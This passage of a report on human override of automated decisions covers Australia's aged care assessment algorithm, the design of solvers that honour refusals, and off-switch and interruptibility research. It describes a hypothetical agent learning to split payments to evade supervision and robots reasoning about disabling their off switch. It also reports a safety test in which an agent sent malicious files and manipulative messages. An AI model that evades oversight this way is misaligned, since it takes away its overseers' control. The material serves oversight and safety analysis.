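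The department prepared talking points for calls to assessment organisations just before the change. Officials were to explain that assessors must accept the calculated level whenever they recommend ongoing home support. Accompanying questions and answers confirmed that this rule also applied to First Nations people, although assessors could choose culturally appropriate scales during the interview. The answer to a question about hardship and other extenuating circumstances described the algorithm's three layers.

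The override button remained in the software. It prompts the assessor for a reason and is still available for end-of-life care, restorative care (a short programme to regain independence), transition care and residential care. The department planned to monitor its use and raise improper overrides with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, though it promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first. It awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year assessment contracts in December 2024, according to *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a notice from the national auditor (ANAO). An assessor who uses the button to change an ongoing level therefore breaks the department's guidance and may also create a contract problem for their employer.

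### The case for consistency

Greg Pugh, the official in charge of home support, told the Senate hearing that "the old system wasn't working". Under the earlier Home Care Packages programme, people with similar clinical needs often received very different help, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Some received more funding than they needed, and the programme accumulated A$4 billion in unspent funds. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20–25% of packages at level four, the highest, but the share reached 60% in some jurisdictions.

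These figures support the government's complaint but do not prove it. Some regions may have older or sicker applicants, so a fair system might approve a larger share of them at the top level. But those differences would have to be very large to explain a rate more than twice the national one. Unspent money is weaker evidence of excessive awards, because people may also be saving for a crisis or unable to find a provider with enough staff. A stronger test would be to have several assessors judge the same applicants independently, then compare the levels they chose.

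The government has good reason to worry about discretion. The bail magistrates in Harris County often disagreed with one another on similar cases, and a pensioner should not lose nursing care because of which assessor was on duty. If the budget is fixed, raising one person's level of care also makes others wait longer, and the assessor does not meet them. Suppose assessors raise 50 people in every 1,000 by one level, worth A$8,000 a year each. The extra A$400,000 could have paid for 16 people on the waiting list at A$25,000 each.

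An algorithm guarantees that identical answers produce identical levels, but not that people with similar needs get similar help, because two assessors may record the same person differently. One may ask Joan whether she can shower alone and accept her answer that she can, while another may notice that she hasn't used the shower for weeks. This is harder to notice in a phone interview. In Joan's case, a difference of one point would change her funding.

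Consistency also has little value if the formula is wrong, because a designer's mistake, unlike an assessor's, affects everyone with the same condition. The government's case for removing the override therefore depends on whether the formula's errors are smaller than the assessors' inconsistency, and the department would have to measure both to find out.

### Complaints and review figures

Ageing Australia, which represents aged care providers, says it has more than 150 examples of older people who received incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Its members earn money from care funded by Support at Home, so they have an interest in higher funding levels, but they also see how clients manage from week to week. In *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026), the Australian Greens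 allege that the algorithm consistently underrates need and leaves people with serious conditions such as motor neurone disease without the minimum support. People with that disease can decline quickly, so a tool that mainly scores present abilities may understate what they will need in a few months.

Some people already receiving care were assessed as needing less care than they already had. Critics treat these results as errors, but they would also occur if, as the government says, the old system was too generous. The government did not reassess people when it moved them from Home Care Packages to Support at Home, so some may learn only when they ask for more help that the new rules would give them a lower level. To determine who is right about a person's needs, an experienced clinician would have to reassess the person without knowing either the old or the new level.

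The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the IAT among several problems that "all too often" speed up older people's decline. The others include long waits, rising prices, co-payments and too much reliance on hardship applications. It would therefore be hard to tell from a person's declining health how much harm the tool had done.

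The department attributes wrong results to what assessors enter, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, replied that this "missed the point". If an assessor enters a wrong answer about Joan's mobility, the assessor can correct it. But if every answer is right and level 4 is still too low for her, the formula is at fault, and more careful data entry will not help.

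People who disagree with their level have 28 days to ask the department for a review. Pugh told the Senate hearing that the department had registered about 800 requests under the new Act since 1 November 2025. It had finalised 181, and 24 of these (13%) had led to a different decision. This is weak evidence that most of the original decisions were sound, because more than three quarters of the requests were still open and the department may have finalised the easiest ones first. The 800 requests covered decisions by assessment organisations in general, so some may have had nothing to do with the algorithm.

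Later figures from Aged Care Guide, which appear to cover the same kind of request, give a different impression.

| Outcome | Number | Share of all 541 | Share of the 224 affirmed or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 17% | 41% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 24% | 59% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 40% | – |
| No legal standing | 102 | 19% | – |

About a quarter of requests led to a change, but the share rises to well over half if only the decisions actually reviewed are counted. A minister could correctly cite the first figure and a critic the second. The early figure of 13% may also have included withdrawn requests, which would make reviews look less successful than they were. We would need to know why 215 people withdrew. Some may have accepted an explanation or received a new assessment, while others may have been too ill to continue.

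Neither percentage measures how often the algorithm is wrong. Suppose it classifies 10,000 people and gets 500 of them wrong. If 10% of those 500 people and 1% of the other 9,500 request a review, there are 145 requests, 50 of them from people who were classified wrongly. If reviewers correct every error they see, they change 34% of the decisions they review, and 450 people still have the wrong level. Now suppose half of the errors come from wrong answers and half from the formula, and reviewers must apply the formula too. They can then correct only 25 of the 145 decisions, or 17%, although the algorithm is still wrong in 5% of all cases.

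A rising success rate could therefore mean that the algorithm is getting worse, that reviewers have more freedom, or that people with stronger cases have learned how to apply. Some original decisions were changed on review, but we can't tell from those cases how many people with a similar problem never asked for one.

### Correcting the answers

As a partial remedy, the department allowed delegates from 29 June 2026 to return an assessment to the assessor before making a decision, so that the assessor could change the answers and run the algorithm again. Previously, an assessment was locked once the assessor had finalised it, even if someone then noticed a mistake. A delegate could request a correction only after the original decision, within 42 days. Under the new process, delegates would see both the original and the revised result, according to training materials described in The Medical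 Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*.

This change helps with omissions and typing errors. If the assessor forgot to record one of Joan's falls, correcting the answer could move her from 49 points to 50, and so to level 5. It does not help someone whose answers are accurate but whose level is still too low. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called the change a "potential workaround" that adds inefficiencies and spares the department from admitting a problem.

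The change also gives assessors a reason to adjust answers until they get the level they think is right. An assessor who believes Joan belongs at level 5 needs only one more point, and the delegate can see whether the edit produced it. An honest correction and a generous reinterpretation of her mobility would look much the same in the record. With an open override, the assessor could leave the answers alone and write that the formula gave too little weight to Joan's memory problems. The department could then count such reasons and correct the formula. Adjusted answers would instead make the formula appear to work.

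Returning a file also takes time, because the assessor has to reopen it, perhaps phone the applicant, and run the tool again. About 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. A short override with a written reason might delay applicants less, though the department would then have to check whether the reasons were good.

### The Senate's bill

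Opposition senator Anne Ruston proposed a more direct remedy, a bill to restore the human override. HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026) reported its introduction in June, when the Ombudsman was already investigating. Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties had signed an open letter calling for human oversight. The Greens and Pocock co-sponsored the bill, and the Senate passed it on 2 July 2026. Only the governing Labor Party opposed it, according to *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, a statement by The Nationals, an opposition party.

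The bill would let a qualified assessor overturn a result if they believed the tool had understated a person's needs or priority. As Aged Care Insite describes it, the override would only work upwards. That protects frail people from harmful underestimates, but overrides could only raise total spending because assessors could not correct awards that were too generous. In the earlier example, 50 increases cost A$400,000, which 50 equal reductions for other people would offset. Few assessors would enjoy telling a client that their award was too high, but the government's claim that the old system gave some people too much would be a reason to let overrides work both ways.

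One-way overrides could also bring back some of the regional differences that the government set out to remove. If assessors in one state raise levels more readily than those in another, people with the same answers will again receive different funding. The department could limit this by asking for written reasons, comparing override rates for similar applicants and having a second clinician check a sample. It already planned to monitor use of the override button, but its representatives could not tell the Senate hearing how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's results.

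As the bill passed the Senate, Aged Care Minister Sam Rae promised that the government would design its own form of human oversight after consultations over the winter. Opponents replied that only legislation would guarantee a human review, as Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*. A minister can introduce an administrative process faster than parliament can change the law, but can also narrow it later without a parliamentary vote. To become law, the bill still had to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. In late October, assessors still had no authority to replace the tool's decisions.

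### The Ombudsman's findings

The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called human oversight, transparency and review essential for protecting older people. The Ombudsman's report of 26 October found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

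Much of the criticism concerned secrecy. The Ombudsman found that public information did not adequately explain how answers lead to results, and said the IAT would be a "technological black box" unless the department made it more transparent. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations from the royal commission into Robodebt, an automated welfare debt scheme. These called for plain explanations, a way to seek review, published business rules and algorithms, and a body to audit automated decisions.

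A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that the algorithm was "not a black box model", and that independent experts could therefore examine it. The official acknowledged in the same email that the Rules set out the first two layers but omitted the regression equations in the third. The official's description did not contradict the Ombudsman's, because the department had a formula that an expert could inspect, but applicants and outside experts could not trace a result through it without the missing equations.

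The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. An expert could check by using the information to calculate levels from the answers in a sample of real assessments, then comparing them with the official levels. If they matched, Joan's adviser could tell her which answer had kept her below level 5, and she could decide whether to challenge it.

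In its reply, the department cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which had informed changes to the algorithm. The larger dataset may have filled some of the gaps that Taylor Fry found. The Ombudsman objected that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. A large number of assessments can show how people answer the questions, but not whether the resulting funding meets their needs.

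The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. The report is good evidence that people lacked an adequate explanation and that officials lacked a way to correct a bad result, but it does not show whether human assessors would have chosen better levels overall. It can still support a limited override, because an agency can correct a result that its own clinicians recognise as unsafe without knowing the overall error rate.

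The Ombudsman recommended legislation to let delegates substitute another decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. How much that helps will depend on what counts as exceptional. A person with a rare disease may qualify easily, while someone with ordinary frailty whose assigned level is slightly too low may not, even if thousands of people are in the same position.

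The government has also announced an independent review of the classification and priority algorithms, which it expects to publish in the first half of 2027. To answer the question the Ombudsman left open, the reviewers could ask clinicians to assess a random sample of applicants without seeing the algorithm's result. Having two clinicians assess each person would let the reviewers compare the algorithm's disagreements with clinicians to the clinicians' disagreements with each other. They would also need to follow people over time, because clinicians can agree on a level that later proves too low.

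### The planned disability budgets

Similar changes are planned for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes plans for computer-guided tools that would generate a person's budget after an assessment of support needs, which critics call "robo-planning". As in aged care, a person would conduct the assessment and software would convert the results into funding, so a participant could agree with every recorded answer and still dispute the budget.

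Parliament has since passed the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026. Health minister Mark Butler's announcement, *Legislation to secure the future of the NDIS passed by the Senate*, lists changes to how support determinations work and whom they apply to. The government also accepted amendments to protect participants who need continuous 24-hour care, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *The NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026*.

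Protecting a named group in law is more predictable than leaving each case to an official. The group's members know the safeguard exists, and the government can estimate its cost. But the safeguard covers only the people lawmakers anticipated. Someone who needs 20 hours of care a day, or whose two moderate disabilities make each other much worse, might fall outside the protected group and still receive an unworkable budget. In such cases, an official's power to change the budget will matter as much in the NDIS as it does in aged care.

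## Building the veto into the system

Besides giving officials an override button, designers can have the software account for refusals as it searches for the best result. They can treat a refusal as a condition the result must meet, penalize results that go against it, rank it above any saving, or have the software pass doubtful cases to a person.

### Constraints, penalties and ranked aims

Suppose a housing office has to place three households in three flats, and the moves would cost these invented amounts.

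| | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diaz | $200 | $500 | $900 |
| Fox | $300 | $400 | $900 |
| Hill | $400 | $700 | $600 |

If nobody objects, a solver puts Diaz in flat 1, Fox in flat 2 and Hill in flat 3, for $1,200 in total. Then the Diaz family refuses flat 1. Let C(x) be the total cost of an allocation x, and v(x) the number of refusals it overrides. With a hard constraint, the solver has to

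minimise C(x), subject to v(x) = 0

It gives flat 2 to Diaz and flat 1 to Fox, for $1,400. Honouring the refusal costs $200, and Fox also gets a different flat.

A constraint fails when people refuse too many options. If all three households refuse flat 1, only two acceptable flats remain, and the solver finds no solution. Somebody then has to set one refusal aside, and the constraint provides no basis for choosing which.

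A penalty avoids this dead end. The solver has to

minimise C(x) + λ × v(x)

where λ is the most the office will spend to honour one refusal. If λ is $250, the solver honours the Diaz family's refusal, which costs $200. But suppose Fox then refuses flat 1 too. The cheapest way to honour both refusals gives flat 1 to Hill and costs $1,700. Putting Diaz in flat 1 after all costs $1,200 plus a penalty of $250, so the solver does that. The Diaz family loses its veto because another household used one.

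Inflation can have the same effect without anyone at the office deciding to weaken the veto. If every move becomes 50% more expensive, honouring the Diaz family's refusal costs $300, and a penalty of $250 no longer protects it.

The office could instead rank refusals first and cost second. The solver finds v\*, the smallest number of refusals that any allocation has to override, and then has to

minimise C(x), subject to v(x) = v\*

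The next table compares the three designs. Each cell names the household that gets flat 1 and the total moving cost.

| Who refuses flat 1 | Hard constraint | Penalty of $250 | Refusals ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Diaz, $1,200 | Diaz, $1,200 | Diaz, $1,200 |
| Diaz | Fox, $1,400 | Fox, $1,400 | Fox, $1,400 |
| Diaz and Fox | Hill, $1,700 | Diaz, $1,200 | Hill, $1,700 |
| All three | No solution | Diaz, $1,200 | Diaz, $1,200 |

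Ranking refusals first gives an answer in every row and never overrides a refusal that it could have honoured. In the last row, though, cost still determines who gets the flat that nobody wants, and it goes to Diaz, the cheapest household to move there.

Ranking aims also lets a trivial gain on the first outweigh any loss on those below it. The solver would honour a complaint about the colour of a kitchen even if doing so cost the office $1 million. The problem gets worse when the first aim is a fine-grained score, such as predicted distress measured to two decimal places. Two allocations then almost never tie, so cost almost never affects the choice, and the solver will accept any cost to reduce distress by 0.01. Designers usually respond by adding a tolerance, which lets cost decide between allocations whose scores are close, and the width of the tolerance then works much like a price.

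A high enough penalty reproduces the ranking exactly. The most expensive allocation in the example costs $1,900, only $700 more than the cheapest, so any λ above $700 gives the results in the last column. An agency whose software uses a penalty can truthfully say that it never trades refusals against money only as long as λ exceeds the largest possible saving.

### A solver that works around its staff

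HIAS, an American refugee resettlement agency, began using a solver called Annie MOORE in 2017, according to *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (2021). Each week the US government assigned a new group of refugees to HIAS, which had to choose a community for each family. Staff had previously done this mostly by hand. Ahani and Trapp explain in *Human-Centric Decision Support Tools* (2021) that staff had to keep track of languages, nationalities, family sizes and the places available in each community.

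Annie first uses records of past arrivals to predict how likely refugees are to find work in each community. The solver then has to

maximise the sum of pᵢⱼ × xᵢⱼ over all families i and communities j

where pᵢⱼ is the number of people in family i expected to have a job 90 days after arrival if they live in community j, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the family goes there and 0 if not. The places available in each community and the services it offers act as constraints.

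The result appears as a set of tiles, with each family inside its recommended community. A staff member can drag a family to another community and immediately see how its score and the expected total for the whole group change. The screen also marks families who have relatives or friends in the programme, because HIAS prefers to keep them close together. To keep the new placement, the staff member clicks a lock on the tile, which sets xᵢⱼ to 1, and runs the solver again to find the best places for everyone else.

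An invented example shows why running it again matters. Three towns have room for one family each, and the table gives the expected number of jobs.

| | Town A | Town B | Town C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Family 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Family 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The solver sends families 1, 2 and 3 to towns A, B and C respectively, for a total of 1.9 jobs. A caseworker knows that family 1 has a sister in town C and locks the family there. If family 3 takes the vacant place in town A, the total drops to 1.6. If the solver instead runs again, it sends family 2 to town A and family 3 to town B, for a total of 1.8. Rerunning the solver keeps family 1 near the sister and reduces the loss from 0.3 jobs to 0.1.

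The software marks a community in red if it lacks a service the family needs, but staff can still lock the family into it. Ahani and Trapp give the example of a community where nobody speaks the family's language but staff know that people speak a similar one. Staff can therefore override the solver's constraints as well as its objective. If they lock every family, the solver has nothing left to optimise and only displays their choices.

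The total on the screen is a forecast, and Ahani and Trapp do not report how many more refugees found work because of Annie. They do report results for a sister tool that matches more than a thousand students at an American university to project centres abroad. In its first year, every student got one of the centres that interested them most, and the office saved about two months of processing time. Showing a similar benefit for refugees' jobs would require a comparison with families whom staff placed without the software. Even that comparison would measure only early employment, which Ahani and Trapp describe as the only indicator of integration widely available in the United States.

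They also argue that many decision tools fail because their intended users do not adopt them. An override can therefore help efficiency even if each use of it lowers the score. Suppose a tool could add 20 jobs a year if all staff used it, but only half do because they cannot change its results, so it adds about 10. If allowing overrides reduced the potential gain by four jobs but persuaded everyone to use the tool, it would add 16.

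The loss that Annie first displayed for an override was incomplete because the solver considered only the current week's arrivals. Locking a family into the last place in a town might do no harm to this week's group but still take the place from a family arriving in June that would do much better there. *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* describes a second version that weighs the value of using a place now against saving it for a later arrival. The same comparison governs the use of a limited number of overrides. HIAS's leaders called the new version a "game-changer" because they could plan a year ahead.

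### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Annie's staff could examine every family, but a tax or benefits agency with millions of cases cannot. One response is learning to defer, in which a program learns from past decisions which cases to settle itself and which to pass to an official. Let m be the chance that the software is wrong about a case, h the chance that the official is wrong about it, c the harm from a wrong decision and r the cost of the official's time. The software should pass the case on if

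c × m > c × h + r

In the next table, a wrong decision does $1,000 of harm and a review costs $60.

| Case | Software wrong | Official wrong | Expected loss if the software decides | Expected loss if the official decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual family arrangement | 20% | 5% | $200 | $110 |
| Missing medical report | 20% | 18% | $200 | $240 |
| Routine renewal | 4% | 1% | $40 | $70 |

Only the first case should go to the official. The software is just as uncertain about the second case, but the official is also missing the report and would do little better. A simpler system that refers every case above a fixed level of uncertainty would send the official both.

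To estimate h, the agency needs past cases in which it knows both what the official decided and what the right decision was. The right decision can be hard to establish. In bail cases, for example, nobody learns how a detained person would have behaved if released. Officials' error rates also depend on their workload. If the software refers 300 cases a day to staff who have time for 200, they will rush, and h will rise above the software's estimate. The agency could instead rank cases by c × (m − h) − r and refer the top 200, leaving out any whose value is not positive.

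The method fails most seriously when the software makes an error with high confidence. If a database records no previous claims for a person who has made several, the software may treat the case as routine and never refer it to an official. The software also has little basis for estimating its error on kinds of cases missing from its training data. To find such errors, the agency has to send officials a random sample of the high-confidence cases.

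Learning to defer also does not give anyone a veto, because neither the official nor the person concerned can send a case the software has kept to human review unless the agency separately gives them that right.

### The off-switch game

A housing solver cannot stop an official from looking at its results, but an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, may be able to choose whether to ask for approval first. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when such a system has reason to let a person stop it.

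Their game has a robot and a human. The robot's objective is to produce as much value as possible for the human, but it is uncertain how much the human values a particular action. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch.
- It can propose the action and wait, which lets the human allow it or switch the robot off.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth zero.

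Suppose an agent at a benefits agency has found what looks like a duplicate claim and could close it. With probability 0.8 the claim is a duplicate, and closing it is worth +10. With probability 0.2 it belongs to a different person who needs the money, and closing it is worth −30. If the agent acts at once, the average value is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

If the agent waits for a reviewer who never makes a mistake, the reviewer approves the good closures and blocks the harmful ones, so the average is 0.8 × 10 = 8. That is 6 more than the agent would average by acting alone, so it has a reason to wait even though acting alone is better than doing nothing.

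This reason depends on the agent's uncertainty. Suppose its designers replace the two possible values with their average, so that it treats every closure as worth exactly +2. A perfect reviewer would then approve every closure, and the agent would gain nothing by waiting. A reviewer who blocked 1% of closures by mistake would reduce the value of waiting to 1.98, so the agent would do better to bypass the review. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot certain of its objective has a reason to bypass the human if the human ever decides wrongly.

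The reviewer's decisions also have to depend on the value of the action. When a competent person presses the off switch, the robot learns that the action was probably harmful. If lightning struck the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from a strike about whether its plan was good, so waiting for one could never be better than both acting and stopping.

Real reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer errs at rate e, blocking that share of good closures and allowing that share of harmful ones, the average value of waiting is

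8 × (1 − e) − 6 × e = 8 − 14e

This is higher than 2 only if e is below 6/14, or about 43%. If each review also lowers the value by 3, to 5 − 14e, review is worthwhile only if e is below 3/14, or about 21%.

The reviewer's two kinds of mistake do different amounts of damage. Let b be the share of good closures that the reviewer blocks and a the share of harmful ones that the reviewer allows. Before the cost of review, the value of waiting is then 8 × (1 − b) − 6 × a. A reviewer who approves everything has b = 0 and a = 1, which yields 2, the same as the agent achieves alone. If each review costs 3, that gain of 2 becomes a loss of 1. In Allegheny County, hotline staff went along with 57% of the wrong "mandatory" flags. A reviewer who allowed that share of harmful closures and blocked no good ones would yield about 4.6, or 1.6 after the cost of review, which is still less than the 2 achieved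 without review.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic reviewer, who errs most often when little is at stake. The chance that this person allows an action worth U is

π(U) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a higher β means more mistakes. With β = 10, the reviewer wrongly blocks 27% of the good closures but wrongly allows only 5% of the harmful ones. Waiting is then worth about 5.6. A reviewer with the same overall error rate, about 22%, whose mistakes were equally common in both groups would produce only 4.9.

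They also derive a formula for a robot whose uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

E[π′] measures how sharply the reviewer's approval rises with the value of the action, and Pr(C) is the chance that the reviewer overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows when the robot is less certain and the reviewer more discerning. The second is what the robot would lose if the same number of overrides came at random. The second term is larger in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has a clear task and the toddler cannot judge its driving, so the car should not offer the child an off switch.

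A designer might try to make a system more cautious by exaggerating its uncertainty. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this gave the system more reason to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss grew when the system had more actions to choose from. In their model, the reviewer is the system's only source of information. If the system could learn about the person's wishes another way, it might do better to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also studies robots overseen by a human who may not always choose rationally.

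The main difficulty for a government is that this reason to accept a veto weakens as the software improves. Suppose a better model cuts the chance of a harmful closure from 20% to 2%. Acting alone is then worth 9.2, and acting under a perfect veto is worth 9.8. Even if the review itself subtracts nothing from that value, it improves the result only when the reviewer errs less than about 6% of the time. If the review subtracts 3, it never improves the result. The calculation would therefore remove a claimant's right to have an official look at the case. The same would happen if the model had not improved and its estimate of its own accuracy was simply too high.

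### When overrides teach a system to avoid them

The off-switch game covers a single decision, but many systems keep learning after people have intervened. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and repeats those that earn the most reward. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for each bill it pays in full and nothing if a supervisor stops the payment. Supervisors check payments above $5,000 and stop half of them, so a large bill earns 5 points on average. If the agent splits the bill into two payments below $5,000, nobody checks them, and it earns 9 points after losing 1 for the extra step. The agent will learn to split payments, although nobody programmed it to avoid supervision.

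A recommendation tool can drift in the same direction if its developers retrain it to maximise the share of recommendations that officials accept. It may learn to make better recommendations, or to make bad ones that officials tend not to question. ICE produced a similar result manually when it changed its detention scores so that supervisors would override them less often.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong addressed this problem in 2016 in work on safe interruptibility, which aims to let people interrupt a learning system without changing what it learns to do. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise it, they treated an interruption as an outside event that forces the system to follow a different policy for a while. If interruptions are not too frequent, some methods still learn the best policy for the original reward. These are off-policy methods, which can estimate the value of one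 course of action while following another. In the payment example, such an agent would learn that a large payment earns 10 when it goes through, and it would have no reason to split the payment because splitting earns only 9.

This works well if the supervisor stops a payment for an unrelated reason, such as maintenance on the bank's system. But if the supervisor stopped large payments because half of them were fraudulent, the agent would keep proposing them, because it learns as if nobody had ever stopped it. In the off-switch game, by contrast, being stopped is useful to the robot because it is evidence that the action was wrong.

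An agency can reduce the conflict by penalizing the harm rather than the interruption. If a fraudulent payment scores −30 whether it goes out whole or in two halves, and an interruption scores zero, the agent gains nothing by splitting the payment. But the agency then has to find fraud in payments that nobody stopped, which requires random audits of small payments as well as large ones.

Another approach is to make the system indifferent to being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe how Nate Soares and colleagues tried to adjust an agent's objective so that it would accept a shutdown and otherwise behave as before. At best, the agent became indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such an agent has no motive to resist a veto, but also none to keep the switch working.

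### Developers' rules for AI agents

An agency that buys a general-purpose AI agent depends partly on how the developer ranks human control against finishing a task. Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which the company opened for six weeks of public consultation on 14 September 2026, puts human control first. Tilo (2026), in *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*, quotes its "single overriding objective" that "humans must retain meaningful control over AI".

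*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes the main rules for human control of Microsoft's MAI models. The models must never resist interruption, override, correction or shutdown, and must not hide information from human auditors. A model working on its own needs an agreed stopping condition, and may not continue past that point or restart without new authorisation. It should have as little access to other systems as the work allows, and should show people any lasting change before making it. Text in files, on websites or in messages from other AI systems carries no authority by default, so hidden instructions in a claimant's letter should not be able to redirect the model.

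A model must fail a task if it could complete it only by meaningfully violating the code. This is a ranked aim, like the housing office's rule that refusals come before cost, and it applies whatever the model thinks of its reviewer. The word "meaningfully" leaves room for judgement, as a tolerance does in a solver. An agency that measures an agent by the share of tasks it completes would record a correct refusal as a failure. Hennis advises organisations to warn their service desks that a model that stops partway may be working as designed.

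The draft is so far a statement of intentions. Microsoft describes it in the text as a "north star", and it does not guarantee how current models behave. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company was not yet using the draft to train models when it was published. Microsoft planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 and use it to guide development from 2027. The code covers only the MAI models, so an agency that uses another developer's model through Microsoft's cloud would not get these commitments.

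Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) includes loss of control among the dangers the company assesses in its most advanced models. It defines loss of control as a model undermining human control until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down.

According to Tilo, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed in August 2026 that an agent had sent malicious files and manipulative messages to real people during a controlled safety test. The agent went beyond the limits of the test, which is a reason to doubt that instructions alone will keep an agent within its task. But the incident does not show how often agents do this, or whether this one would have obeyed a command to stop.

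An agency could test whether an agent stops when told to by interrupting it partway through realistic tasks. If the agent stops in all 300 tests, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. In a department that interrupts agents 50,000 times a year, that would be up to 500 failures. Hennis recommends treating the code as evidence about a supplier, not as a control, because a buyer cannot rely on a safeguard it has not verified. For high-stakes actions, an agency can add a control that does not depend on the agent's behaviour, such as a payment system that rejects any transfer without an official's signature.

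### Who sets the numbers

Every design in this section includes a choice that a person must make. In the housing example, the system honours the Diaz family's refusal, when it is the only one, if the penalty is $250, but overrides it if the penalty is $150. A programmer could switch from the first to the second by editing one number, and the family would see only that the office had offered them flat 1 again.

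The threshold for review depends just as much on a value judgement. The limits of 43% and 21% in the off-switch example are based on the assumption that wrongly closing someone's claim is three times as bad as closing a duplicate is good. The next table varies only that ratio, with the cost of review still at 3.

| Value of a wrongful closure | Value of acting without review | When a review is worthwhile |
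|---|---|---|
| −10 | 6 | Never |
| −30 | 2 | If the reviewer errs less than about 21% of the time |
| −60 | −4 | If the reviewer errs less than 25% of the time |

In the first row, the agent should close claims without asking anyone. In the last row, it should close a claim only if a sufficiently good reviewer approves. A manager who wants to spend less on reviewers can therefore justify closing claims without review by entering a low figure for the harm to claimants. Accurate data on reviewers' mistakes would not prevent this, because people could still disagree about how bad it is to lose a month's benefits.

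Designers also have to decide whose refusal counts. Microsoft's draft code puts its own rules first, then the policies of the organisation that deploys the model, then the preferences of its users. If a benefits agency deploys the model and a caseworker uses it, the claimant has no place in that order unless the agency's policy provides one.

The two matching tools that Ahani and Trapp describe differ in the same way. Students could name project centres they would not go to, and the software took this into account. In Annie, only the resettlement staff can move a family and lock the placement. A programmer could add a list of refused communities for each family, since the solver already handles such constraints, but HIAS would first have to decide that families should have a veto.

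## Legal rights to a human decision

HIAS could give refugee families a veto by adding a constraint to its solver, and could remove it just as easily. An agency cannot remove a right that comes from a statute, a constitution or a line of court decisions. Some of these laws set conditions that an agency must meet before it automates a decision, and others let people challenge the result afterwards. Meeting the conditions and handling challenges both take time and money, so courts and lawmakers also have to decide how much weight to give efficiency.

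### Officials must keep an open mind

In English law, an official with a discretionary power may follow a policy but must be willing to listen to people who say it does not fit their case. An official who refuses has "fettered" the discretion, and a court can quash the decision. *AI and Public Law* (Sales 2025), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, applies this rule to software. Authorities may not "pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases". A program that applies the same formula to everyone does this unless someone can depart from the formula.

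Suppose the legal test is whether an applicant is "of good character", and the software rejects anyone with a recent conviction. One applicant writes that hers was for blocking a road during a protest when she was 18. A caseworker who signs the refusal without reading her letter has probably acted unlawfully. Refusing her after reading it would probably be lawful, because the rule protects her chance to persuade someone but does not guarantee the result.

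English law also restricts who may decide. A minister's officials can usually act in the minister's name, but Sales warns that nobody should assume this permission extends to a machine. Officials may take advice, as long as the adviser does not dictate the decision. An agency that uses software for advice would need to show that the official exercised real oversight, had the authority and competence to change the result, and considered all the relevant data.

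These rules apply only where the official has discretion, so a legislature can avoid them by writing the formula into law, as Australia did for home care funding. The rules can also restrict an override. Sales notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes recognised a person's right to have an application decided under the state's own policy. An official may also have to hear from a person before departing from a policy that favours them.

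German law sets out in advance which decisions an agency may fully automate. Ferrari Zumbini reports in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* that since 2017 Germany has allowed fully automated decisions only when they involve no discretion and a specific legal provision authorises the automation. According to Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, the Spanish regions of Catalonia and Andalusia have a similar rule. Such rules are easier to apply than the English one because nobody has to prove afterwards what an official was thinking.

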